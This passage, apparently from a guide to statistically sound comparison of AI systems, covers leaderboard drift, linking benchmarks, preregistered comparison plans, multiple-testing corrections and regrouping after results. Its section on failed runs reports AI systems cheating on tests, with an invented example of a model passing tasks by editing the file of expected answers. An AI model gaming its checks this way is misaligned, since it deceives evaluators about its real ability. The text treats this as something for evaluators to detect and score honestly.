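One study used public records from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, a tie, or "both are bad". To hold the models constant, the study kept only votes on dated snapshots and models with fixed open weights, which left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early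 and a late period.

Votes that choose a winner are safer to pool across months than "both are bad" votes. In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of the votes that chose a winner had no trend. Preferences between models were less steady in 2023, when the platform had few votes. Voters need their own standard of what is acceptable to call both answers bad, but they can choose a winner by comparing the two answers in front of them.

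The change barely showed in the overall figures. Across all votes, including those on newer models, "both are bad" made up 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The models had improved greatly, but the judges had become harsher, and the two trends almost cancelled out.

Chen and colleagues then tested a correction on 18 frequently judged models. For each model, they used pairs that didn't include it to estimate the monthly drift, then subtracted that drift from its results. The correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise after the correction, and one had a significant fall.

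An evaluator can use the same method on a smaller scale. Suppose human judges accept 80% of Alder's answers in March and 76% of a newer system's answers in September. They also accept 70% of a frozen reference system's answers in March and 62% in September. Alder scored ten points above the reference and the newer system scored 14 points above it, so the newer system is probably better despite its lower score. This assumes that the judges became stricter by the same amount with every system. Several references at different levels of ability would help the evaluator check that assumption, since stricter judging may lower the score of a system with 98% of its answers accepted by fewer points than that of a system with 60%.

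The correction doesn't depend on why the verdicts changed. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to pickier judges because it persisted for the same voters, on easy prompts, and between changes to the website. But they had no prompt texts. Their data also stop in August 2024, so the study doesn't show how fast standards are rising now. A company that cares whether today's customers are satisfied may also want the uncorrected score.

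### Comparing two systems through a third

The reference system in that example makes an indirect comparison possible. It links two systems that nobody tested together. Suppose one laboratory tests Alder and a system C, which score 70% and 60%. Another laboratory tests Birch and C on its own tasks, and they score 75% and 68%. Then

(Alder − C) − (Birch − C) = 10 − 7 = 3

The indirect comparison puts Alder three points ahead, although Birch has the higher raw score. An indirect comparison is always less certain than either of the differences it combines. If each laboratory's difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, the indirect difference has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 10.

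Comparing Alder and Birch through C is valid only if C is the same system at both laboratories. If a faulty host lowered C's score by four points at the first laboratory, C should have scored 64% there. Alder's lead over C would then be six points, and Birch would be one point ahead of Alder.

The laboratories' settings must also not favour either system. If the first laboratory's harness gives Alder six extra points and C none, Alder's lead over C is only four points in a neutral harness, and Birch is three points ahead of Alder. The evaluator can check for this by adding a second linking system, D. If Alder is three points ahead of Birch when compared through C but six points behind when compared through D, the settings probably suit some systems better than others. Testing Alder and Birch directly on a sample of the tasks is a better check.

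Ranking models by pairwise votes involves thousands of indirect comparisons. The Bradley-Terry method, which Chatbot Arena adopted in December 2023, gives each model a single strength, and the odds that one model beats another are the ratio of their strengths. If A wins 75% of its votes against C, its odds are 3 to 1. If C wins 60% against B, its odds are 1.5 to 1. The method multiplies these odds and predicts that A would beat B at 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time. The prediction can be wrong if people comparing A and C mostly asked for code while people comparing C and B mostly asked for poems, because C may be much better at one than the other.

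Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* describes a test of four ranking methods. The researchers built rankings from part of the votes and checked them against votes they had held back. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons, so a new model with few votes could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a method from competitive video gaming, coped better with uneven numbers. Results from Elo, the chess system Arena used before, depended heavily on its settings. Elo is meant for players whose skill changes over a career, but a fixed model's skill doesn't change, so the order of its matches should not matter.

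### Different benchmarks

A plain average across benchmarks is valid only if every system took the same ones and equal weights make sense. Suppose one system, Alder, scores 88% on each of three easy benchmarks. Another, Birch, scores 90% on each of those three and 10% on a very hard one that nobody gave Alder. Birch is ahead on every benchmark they share, but it averages 70% against Alder's 88%. The simplest solution is to average only the scores on benchmarks that both systems took.

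Statistical linking lets an evaluator use the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

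1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty but different slopes, 0.21 and 0.08, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI but only 59% on WeirdML. If one model were tested only on ARC-AGI and another only on WeirdML, scores of 72% and 59% would suggest equal capability, but plain averages would put the models 13 points apart.

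The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field, and that developers can train for particular benchmarks. Developers can also publish only their best scores. Epoch AI reduces this last problem by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. An evaluator using such an index can leave out one benchmark at a time and check whether the models' ranking changes.

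The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links benchmarks through the models they share, but one model may cover several systems. In a 2026 table, Epoch AI lists one ECI value, 153.72, for GPT-5.2 at four levels of reasoning effort, and one value for Kimi K2.5 whether or not it ran through the host Fireworks. The ECI can therefore describe broad progress, but it can't show a buyer which host or effort level to choose. A model's value may also shift when Epoch AI adds other models' results, so two ECI values are comparable only if they come from the same edition.

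### Systems grouped as a family

A statement such as "open-weight models are four months behind closed ones" treats many systems as two groups. It assumes that the evaluator has a sensible rule for assigning systems to groups and that the group result answers the reader's question. The 2026 estimates of this gap differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Measure | How far open models trail |
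|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, September | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated cyberattacks | Almost 7 months |

Averaging the scores of all open models would not show what open models can do now. Epoch AI's table includes open models as different as Llama 2-13B, from 2023, with an ECI of 105, and Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, with an ECI of 152. Epoch AI instead took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the latest date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. This gave an average lag of four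 months. Using the same models and scores, but requiring the open model's estimated ECI to be higher than the leader's, raised the lag to six months.

Which members of a model family are included also affects the gap. Kimi K2.6 has an ECI of 151.6. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, has 159.4, and the ordinary GPT-5.5 has 158.2. Leaving out the Pro version reduces the closed models' lead over Kimi from 7.8 points to 6.6.

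UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports on two candidates for the leading open model. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short cyber tasks. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not itself at the frontier. A third open model, Kimi K3, soon took the lead from GLM-5.2, which it beat in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to The Decoder.

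AISI controlled one source of change by using the same 70 tasks, out of 96, that it had used for earlier models. On those tasks, the gap, which was between six and ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed. The comparison with the long attacks is weaker evidence, as AISI says, because it uses fewer tests.

The two estimates have known biases in opposite directions. AISI did not tune its procedure for the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too small, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't release all of their best models. Averaging the two estimates wouldn't reliably cancel these errors. Adding AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* to the average could also count some evidence twice, because the report's range of four to eight months comes from external data that may overlap with Epoch AI's.

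Comparing the best members also favours the larger group. Suppose open and closed models have the same distribution of ability, with a standard deviation of three ECI points. The best of 20 closed models would be about two points above the best of five open ones on average, just because there are more of them. A buyer benefits from that wider choice, but the gap wouldn't show that closing a model's weights makes it more capable. The groups also differ in resources. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

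An evaluator who wants a family average has to decide how to count models with shared ancestry. Suppose that eight of ten open models are versions of the same base model, retrained by different groups. Those eight score 60% each, and the two unrelated models score 72% and 74%. The plain average is 62.6%. Averaging the eight first and then weighting the three lineages equally gives 68.7%. A group of closed models that averages 66% would rank above the open family by the first method and below it by the second.

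Shared ancestry also makes the average less certain than the number of models suggests. If the scores of n related models correlate at ρ, their effective sample size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eight models with a correlation of 0.9 have an effective sample size of 8/7.3, or 1.1, so the eight descendants provide little more information than one model. The ten open models together provide about as much information as three independent ones. If independent models typically vary by six points, the standard error of the family average is about 3.5 points, compared with 1.9 for ten unrelated models.

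Settings can also inflate the count of models. Claude Opus 4.6 is a single model, but it has at least five rows in Epoch AI's table, one for each reasoning setting. Some developers use distillation, training one model on another's answers, so an open model may be partly descended from a closed one. The evaluator should record such links where developers disclose them and not count the two models as independent evidence.

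## Writing the rules down before the results exist

An evaluator uses a comparison plan to record her choices about weights, hours of tuning, refusals and the like before she has any scores. For the six spreadsheet systems described earlier, three or four pages and the table of 15 pairs would be enough.

### The eight clauses

| Clause | What it settles | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
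| Eligible systems | Which systems take part, by name or by a rule for later releases | She adds a weak rival after seeing that her favourite needs one |
| Identity records | The fields to fill in, and the mismatches that stop a run | Two versions of a model end up under one name |
| Permitted pairs | "Rank", "side by side" or "do not compare" for every pair | She ranks only the pairs that came out well |
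| Pooling | Which results she will combine, and with what weights | She averages in the runs that help |
| Ties | The smallest gap that matters, and what to print when the data can't decide | Half a point is a win for one system and a tie for another |
| Error control | The number of tests and the threshold for each | With enough pairs, chance alone produces a winner |
| Failed and rule-breaking runs | How to mark blank answers, crashes and cheating | One model's score can take several very different values |
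| Withdrawn or changed systems | What happens to partial results | A newer model finishes an older one's tasks |

The identity form and the list of pairs can go into the plan unchanged. The other clauses need more careful wording, because a stranger should be able to apply them to a difficult case and reach the same answer as the evaluator.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives a general procedure for writing such plans. Their protocol covers any evaluation of any kind of AI, and they think it will help small and medium-sized teams most. A team first sets its goals, then designs the evaluation, then plans the project, and registers the output of all three stages before going further. The team may return to an earlier stage if it learns something, and a finished evaluation may lead to a second round with new goals. Registration lets others see when the evaluation's results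 influenced a change of goals.

Of the three early stages, the goals should cover the question and the tested factor, the design should cover the fixed context and the permitted pairs, and the project plan should cover the number of runs, the thresholds and the rules for failures. Carro and colleagues also say that one reason for having a protocol is that a developer can choose to compare its system with rivals only where the results favor it. A registered list of pairs makes this easy to spot. If the plan lists ten pairs and the report ranks seven, readers can ask about the other three.

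### Rules for models that nobody has released yet

An evaluator who names her systems in the plan has little trouble with eligibility. It is harder to write a rule that will pick out the right model from next month's releases. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* set out to write such a rule for studies that use a language model to label data. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, and in these studies a researcher can do it by rewording the prompt until the labels support her claim.

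The researchers chose two tasks on which any effect had to be false. In one, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI, though the reviews predate the public chatbots. In the other, it judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. It did this for 100 pairs of days, and on average the second day did not have fewer calories than the first. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They counted a false effect if a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

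The plan they registered on 25 March 2026 admitted general-purpose conversational models from the same four companies, if they came out after the registration and appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. It excluded models labelled mini, lite, nano or small and those built for special purposes. If several qualified at once, the plan was to test the one that had appeared earliest on OpenRouter. Any model that gave unusable answers more than half the time would be dropped.

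Grok 4.20 qualified six days later. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the last model before the registration, only one did so on Grok 4.20. The researchers then tested five later releases as a follow-up. Across the whole series, 17 of 23 false effects on the review task and 32 of 44 on the diary task disappeared on the next model.

The diary figure of 73% is weak evidence that a prompt which misleads one model often fails to mislead the next. With 100 pairs, a model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of the false effects would vanish on the next model even if no prompt had any lasting influence. The review task gives better evidence. But four of the six later models produced a false effect with at least one combination, so a researcher could still have found one by waiting for a new model and then searching. Requiring researchers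 to choose a single combination in advance prevents this kind of search.

That part carries over to rankings. An evaluator can settle the harness, prompts and pairs using today's models, and then apply them to a model she can't have tested. Her eligibility clause might read:

> We will test the first model that meets all these conditions: one of the four companies named above releases it after the date of this plan, any customer can use it through the company's own programming interface, the company describes it as general-purpose, and its name does not include "mini", "lite" or "nano". If two models qualify on the same day, we will test the cheaper one. If more than half of a model's answers to the 20 trial tasks are unreadable, we will report this and move to the next model that qualifies.

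She also needs a sentence about new model families, because companies rename their products. Even a careful list can miss a model. GPT-5.4 came out 20 days before the registration, but the plan left it off the list of earlier models, and the researchers added it afterwards. The seven combinations in the headline result are the ones that worked on GPT-5.4. Starting from GPT-5.3 Chat instead would give five false effects, none of which appeared on Grok 4.20, so the omission did no harm here.

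### Pooling benchmarks that resemble each other

The apparently neutral rule "we will average the five benchmarks equally" gives extra weight to any ability that several of them test. Suppose three of the five are nearly identical coding tests. Alder scores 80% on each of those and 60% on the other two, while Birch scores 70% on all five. Alder leads by 72% to 70%. If the three coding tests together count as one benchmark, Alder's average falls to 66.7% and Birch leads.

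Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, calculate such weights from written descriptions of the benchmarks. Software turns each description into a list of numbers and measures the distance d between every two. The weight of benchmark i is then

weight of i = 1 / Σⱼ k(dᵢⱼ), where k(d) = e^(−d²/2h²)

The similarity k is 1 for identical descriptions and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and h sets how near two descriptions must be to count as similar. Each benchmark is also compared with itself, so one that resembles no other has a weight of 1, and three identical ones each have a weight of 1/3. An evaluator can calculate these weights before running any model, which makes them easy to register.

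Lin and Lin use the weights while fitting a common ability scale, much as Epoch AI does for its index. They took 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, and added four copies of one benchmark at a time. The copies moved a model by 1.95 places on average with equal weights, and by 0.63 with the new weights. But when only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had one on the copies, the new weights did worse than equal weights, moving models by 0.76 places compared with 0.68. This happened because a model with a score on only one of the five versions got a fifth of the intended weight for that ability. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it took, cut the movement to 0.15 places.

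The weights did not clearly improve predictions of scores on other benchmarks, so the reason to use them is that they stop duplicate tests from changing the ranking. Two tests with similar descriptions may also measure different abilities. An evaluator with only five benchmarks could group them by hand, as long as she records the groups in the plan.

### Why a short list of pairs helps

If six systems are equally good and the evaluator tests all 15 pairs at the usual 5% level, the chance of declaring at least one false winner is more than a third. The Bonferroni correction brings this chance down to 5% or less by dividing the 5% level equally among the tests. Each test then uses a level of 0.33% with 15 pairs, or 0.83% if the plan permits only six.

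The table shows what this means for 400 tasks, using the standard error of 2.3 points from the evaluator's task-by-task comparison of Alder and Birch. The last column gives the chance of detecting a difference if one system is really eight points better.

| Permitted pairs | Level for each pair | Smallest gap that counts | Chance of detecting a true gap of eight points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67% | 5.5 points | 86% |
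| 6 | 0.83% | 6.1 points | 80% |
| 15 | 0.33% | 6.8 points | 71% |
| 55 | 0.09% | 7.6 points | 56% |

Leaving out pairs that aren't relevant to her questions therefore makes the remaining tests more sensitive without adding tasks. With 15 pairs instead of six, she would need about 18% more tasks for the same 80% chance of detecting a real gap. This works only if she shortens the list before she sees the scores. If she looks at all 15 gaps, picks the six largest and tests each at 0.83%, she has still had 15 chances of a false positive.

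The Holm correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni and finds at least as many differences. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With five tests, she compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

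*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used this method to test whether language models give less medical information to a patient than to a doctor asking about the same case. The p-values for five models were 0.002, 0.003, 0.014, 0.032 and 0.150. Without correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. With Bonferroni, which compares each p-value with 0.01, two are significant. With Holm, three are significant, because the third p-value, 0.014, is below 0.05/3 but the fourth, 0.032, is above 0.05/2. The plan has to state which approach will be used, because each gives a different count.

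A result that is statistically significant by itself can also stop being significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Lin and Lin report one effect with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.050, just above zero. After a Holm correction for 20 comparisons, its p-value was 0.61.

### When to call a tie

If the test finds no winner, the two systems may be equally good, or the data may be too thin to tell. Many reports treat both cases as ties. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses published answers to individual questions to compare models with shrunken versions of them, usually made by storing the weights at lower precision. In the newer of two collections, the data for 78% of the comparisons were too thin to show either that the two versions differed or that they were within two points of each other.

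A claim of equality needs its own test, and the evaluator has to start by choosing a margin m, the largest gap that she would call unimportant. She calls the systems practically equal if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies between −m and +m. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of showing this, when the systems really are equal, is

n = 6.18 × d / m²

where d is the share of tasks that one system solves and the other doesn't. The 6.18 comes from the 90% interval and the 80% chance. If Alder and Birch differ on 20% of tasks and the margin is three points, she needs 6.18 × 0.20/0.03², or about 1,370 tasks. With 400, the interval extends about 3.7 points to each side of the observed gap, so it can never fit inside the margin. She should find this out before she promises to report ties.

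Her tie clause might read:

> We will rank A above B if the Holm-corrected test finds a difference in A's favour. We will call A and B practically equal if the 90% interval for their difference lies between −3 and +3 points. If both are true, we will print "practically equal" and give the gap. If neither is true, we will print "not resolved".

The third sentence covers an interval such as 0.5 to 2.5 points, which shows a real difference that is too small to matter. The plan should also state whether the report will compare systems in pairs or group them into tiers. As with a budget tolerance, A can be practically equal to B, and B to C, while A clearly beats C.

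### Blank answers, crashes and cheating

Failing to decide in advance how to treat runs that go wrong is often the most damaging omission. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating.

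A simpler invented case shows that a ranking can depend on how cheating is treated. Birch attempts 400 tasks, solves 220 honestly, fails 120, and passes the other 60 by editing the file that contains the expected answers. Alder solves 240, or 60%, and never cheats.

| Treatment of the 60 tasks | Birch | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 220/400 = 55% | Alder |
| Leave them out | 220/340 = 65% | Birch |
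| Count them as successes | 280/400 = 70% | Birch |

If Birch cheats on a task, an evaluator can defend counting the task as a failure, because a customer who asked for a correct figure didn't get one. Leaving the task out is also defensible, because nobody knows how Birch would have done without cheating. But leaving such tasks out usually inflates a system's score, because models have more reason to cheat on tasks they find hard. For most rankings, it is better to count them as failures and print the number of cheating runs beside the score.

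Blank answers cause the same problem. Gringras scored each reply from 0 to 4 for harm through missing information and subtracted the doctor's score from the patient's, so a positive gap meant a model withheld more from patients. GPT-5.2 returned 18 blank replies in the scored set, 17 of them to doctors. With blanks scored as the worst possible answer, its gap was −0.52, so it seemed to withhold more from doctors. Without them, its gap was +0.41, in line with the other five models.

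Counting blank replies is reasonable because a doctor using these settings would often have received nothing. Excluding them is also reasonable, because GPT-5.2 had used up its output length limit in almost all of its blank replies in the full run, and a higher limit might have prevented them. Gringras had registered a rule that excluded blanks, and published both figures. Without the rule, readers could not know whether the result had influenced the choice of headline figure.

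A clause for all these cases might read:

> A blank or unreadable answer counts as a failure. If the connection fails before any reply arrives, we will resend the same request up to three times. If a system passes a task by changing the marking, finding the hidden answers or leaving the permitted environment, the task counts as a failure. Two people who cannot see the system's name will identify these runs before anyone calculates a score. We will also report each score with those tasks left out and with them counted as successes.

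### When a system disappears or changes

A system that changes partway through its tasks has an incomplete run, which the evaluator can show but not rank. The plan also has to say what happens to everybody else. If one of six systems drops out, the 15 pairs shrink to ten, and the Bonferroni level for each pair rises from 0.33% to 0.5%. A pair with a p-value of 0.004 would then become significant because an unrelated system had vanished. An evaluator who noticed this could find a reason to disqualify the sixth system. Keeping the original threshold removes the temptation:

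> If a system becomes unavailable or returns a different model name before it finishes, we will report its answers as an incomplete run and leave it out of every ranking. We will not replace it with its successor in this evaluation. We will keep the registered thresholds for the remaining pairs. If a system becomes unavailable after it finishes, we will keep its result and report the dates of the run.

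She may prefer to admit successors, particularly in a year-long study. If so, each successor enters as a new system under the eligibility clause and starts from the first task.

### Running a pilot before freezing the numbers

Several clauses contain numbers that an evaluator can't sensibly guess, such as the tie margin, the permitted difference between repeat runs and the rate of unreadable answers that disqualifies a model. Zhu and Zhang set stability thresholds that turned out to be unattainable. They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand requests would have exposed the problem, far fewer than the nearly 53,000 they made. They also found that more data wouldn't have fixed one of the designs, since a simulated version with 748,000 requests failed in all 500 trials.

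They recommend measuring first, then simulating, then freezing the thresholds. For the spreadsheet evaluation, the pilot could use 40 spare tasks and two older models outside the comparison. The evaluator runs each model twice and records how many marks change between runs, how often the two models differ, how many answers are unreadable and what a task costs. She then simulates results for systems with known differences, adds the measured noise and applies her draft rules. If two systems ten points apart come out as "not resolved" half the time, she needs more tasks or fewer pairs.

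Using older models and spare tasks in the pilot matters because a pilot on the real systems would show the evaluator which ones are likely to win. For the same reason, the pilot's results should stay out of the final scores.

### Proving what came first

A hash of the finished plan can prove that nobody has altered it, but not when the evaluator wrote it, since she could calculate a hash at any time. Dates in her version-control history are also weak evidence, because the software lets users set them. She needs a third party to record the date. Public registries such as AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework (OSF) do this when they receive a plan.

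The same method works for private tasks. She deposits the hash of the task file, keeps the file secret, and later shows it to an auditor, who can confirm that no task has changed. If the file is very short, she should add random text before hashing it, or someone could guess the contents and check the guess against the hash.

Next, she has to show when she got the results. The replies she saved have timestamps, but she could edit those, so bills or usage records from the companies that served the models are better evidence. Zhu and Zhang kept a log that let them add entries but not edit old ones, and they linked every number in their paper to a file with a published hash.

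None of this rules out a secret earlier run. An evaluator could test six public models in May under a different account, write her plan in June to suit the results, register it, and run everything again in July with perfect records. The July run can rule this out only if it uses something she couldn't have had in June, such as a model released later or tasks that another organisation wrote and kept private until July.

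### Recording departures from the plan

Few evaluations go exactly as planned, and a report with no deviations may just have a careless author. The *IatroBench* paper includes a table that sets each registered test beside the analysis as Gringras ran it. Some of the entries are unflattering:

| Registered | What happened |
|---|---|
| No pilot data in the main analysis | 540 of the 785 main scores came from a pilot |
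| No general instruction before each question | Every model received a one-line instruction |
| Leave out blank answers when testing whether each model omits important information | Blanks counted as the worst score. All six models met the criterion, against five under the registered rule |
| Check the main scoring method against physicians, and revise it if they agree too little | Gringras did not run the check |

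The third row is the most useful because it gives the result under both rules. The first row records a serious departure, since most of the main scores came from data that existed before the registered phase began. Readers can discount the findings accordingly, which they could not do if the paper had only been described as preregistered. However, the table does not show when Gringras made each change or whether he had already seen the affected results.

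The frozen files in Singh's compressed-models study include dated amendments, with a record of whether anyone had inspected the results before each decision. The plan also lists two pairs of models whose results were already known when it was written, and excludes them from the headline figures.

One amendment corrects a misreading of the plan. Singh wanted to count how many published claims of equality rested on too few test questions. The plan set a margin of two points and allowed for also using a claim's own margin if one was stated. No claim stated one, but Singh had treated each source's largest reported loss as its margin. This raised the count from one to five, which another correction later reduced to four. The figure of four was public for ten days before Singh withdrew it and returned to one claim out of 11. The paper gives the whole sequence, including which way each decision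 moved the result. It also discloses that a software repair enlarged the data by 44% after Singh had seen results.

A deviation record for a ranking can combine the two formats. Each entry needs the registered rule, what the evaluator did instead, the date, the reason, whether she had seen any scores, and the ranking under both versions. If she can no longer apply the original rule, she says so.

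### Objections

Preregistering an evaluation of models already on sale involves no wait, and a group that tests every major release can reuse most of its plan's text. Critics worry that a careful plan will be out of date before anyone uses it, because developers release new models every few weeks. This worry is partly justified for a team that must advise on a new model this week and has no plan to adapt, but even that team can write down the permitted pairs and the rule for failed runs in an hour. The strictest version of preregistration requires waiting for the next model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* reports a median wait of about ten days and a mean of 14.5 for an evaluator who will accept a model from any of four companies. An evaluator who wants one company's next model may wait much longer, since eligible Anthropic models came out 48 days apart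 on average by the study's release dates.

A plan allows extra analyses if the report labels them, which addresses a second worry, that evaluators will stop looking for things they didn't expect. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between patients and doctors, but the data didn't support this. Gringras drew another possible explanation from the same data, that each model starts to withhold information once a case seems risky enough, and presents it as an idea that came after the results. Another team can now register a test of it. The drawback for the author is having to report the failed prediction more prominently than the more interesting new idea.

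Gaming is a harder problem, because someone could register 20 plans in private and publish only the one that worked. If each plan has an independent 5% chance of a false success, there is a 64% chance that at least one will falsely succeed. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes every registration public after a set period, so readers can look for the others. Someone who used different registries or reworded each plan might still escape notice.

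A cleverer researcher could register the prompt that had misled the most models so far. In the next-model study's simulations of this and a similar strategy, at least 60% of the false effects still failed to carry over. With models from only one company, at least 50% failed to carry over, though some of those samples were very small.

When a model is already on sale, a registry can't rule out that the evaluator secretly tested it before registering her plan. Readers can still use the plan to check that she reported every comparison she promised, but they have to take her word that she hadn't seen the results when she registered it.

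## Regrouping systems after the results are seen

An evaluator can report every score correctly and still change the conclusion by changing which systems she compares. Readers rarely notice, because the new group looks reasonable and they don't know what the old one was.

### Six ways to regroup

Suppose the plan puts three served models in one comparison class: hosted Birch (scoring 70%), the Alder endpoint (68%), and Birch on the evaluator's own machines (65%). Under this plan, hosted Birch ranks first in its class. Alder Chat, the application built on Alder, scores 71% but belongs to a separate class. An evaluator who wants Alder to win has at least six ways to make that happen.

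| Form | What she does | New headline |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a class | Separates models with private weights from open ones | Alder is the best closed model (it is the only one) |
| Merging two classes | Lists applications and served models together | Alder Chat comes first |
| Moving one system | Reclassifies hosted Birch as an application, because its host adds a content filter | Alder leads the served models |
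| Dropping one system | Calls hosted Birch "not comparable", because its host won't name its software | Alder leads the served models |
| Choosing a representative | Ranks developers, and lets Alder Chat stand for Alder's | Alder's developer leads, 71 to 70 |
| Changing the tested factor | Ranks models regardless of serving route, and averages Birch's two scores | Alder leads, 68 to 67.5 |

A careful plan might have included several of these rules from the start, but she can keep all six in reserve until she knows which one she needs. Dropping even one rival can double her favourite's chance of winning. If six systems are equally good, her favourite comes first one time in six. If she may drop one rival for a plausible reason, the favourite also wins when it comes second, which raises its chance to one in three.

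### How sorting creates a gap

Suppose six systems each answer 400 separate questions, and each has a 70% chance of getting any question right. Each score then has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the evaluator divides the systems into two groups of three before the test, the expected difference between the group averages is zero.

Now suppose she waits for the scores and puts the top three in one group. On average, six ordered draws from a normal distribution lie 1.27, 0.64 and 0.20 standard deviations above the mean, and the same distances below it. The sorted scores will therefore look something like 72.9, 71.5, 70.5, 69.5, 68.5 and 67.1, and the expected gap between the two groups is

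2 × (1.27 + 0.64 + 0.20)/3 × 2.3 ≈ 3.2 points

If she gave the same six systems new questions and kept the groups as they were, the expected gap would return to zero.

An ordinary 95% interval for the difference between two groups of three extends 3.7 points to each side. It assumes that every repetition of the evaluation would compare the same two groups. Either group could then lead, and the gap would exceed 3.7 points only 5% of the time. When the scores determine the groups, the first group can never be behind. The gap then exceeds 3.7 points in about a third of evaluations, so the interval excludes zero about six times as often as it should. Giving all the systems the same questions does not correct this. If their scores correlate at 0.5, the expected gap shrinks to 2.3 points, but the interval shrinks in proportion.

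She could try to correct for her freedom to choose the groups. There are 10 ways to divide six systems into two groups of three, and a Bonferroni correction for 10 tests raises the smallest gap that counts from 3.7 to 5.3 points. But if she would also have accepted splits of one and five or two and four, there are 31 ways to divide them, and if she would have accepted any number of groups, there are 203. After the results are in, neither she nor anyone else can say how many of these she would have considered.

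A reason for the grouping is usually easy to find, because AI systems differ in many ways, such as country, size, host, whether the weights are open, and whether reasoning is on. Suppose five such labels each split the six systems into two groups of three, in ways unrelated to the scores. Each label has a 1 in 10 chance of putting the top three together, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

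### Star signs and aspirin

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago, when they began looking for groups of patients who benefited more or less than others from a treatment. The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks, published in *The Lancet* in 1988. Over five weeks, 9.4% of the patients who received aspirin died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those who received a placebo. To show how misleading subgroups could be, the researchers divided the patients by star sign.

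| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| The other ten signs | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Aspirin seems to harm people born under Gemini and Libra and to help everybody else. Picking out the two worst signs after seeing the results explains most of this difference. Each sign accounts for only about 150 deaths, so the measured benefit varies a good deal by chance from sign to sign. Even if aspirin helped everyone equally, the two worst signs of the twelve would, on average, show almost no benefit.

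Statisticians usually recommend an interaction test here, which checks whether the effect of the treatment differs between the subgroups. On its own, it would not have helped, because it does not account for the number of ways the subgroups could have been chosen. If the comparison had been planned, these percentages would give a p-value of about 0.002. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, and multiplying by 66 raises the p-value to roughly 0.1.

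Medical journals turned the lesson into rules. Since 2005, the leading journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. In guidelines issued in 2007, the *New England Journal of Medicine* asks authors to report how many subgroup analyses they planned and how many they added later, and to include interaction tests. The CONSORT reporting standard of 2010 requires authors to distinguish analyses they specified in advance from exploratory ones. Researchers may still analyse unplanned subgroups under these rules, as long as they identify them as unplanned.

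An AI evaluation includes far fewer systems than a clinical trial has patients, so moving one system to a different group can change the overall result. But evaluators can often retest a suspicious subgroup within a week, which is rarely possible in a clinical trial.

### One public score from 27 private variants

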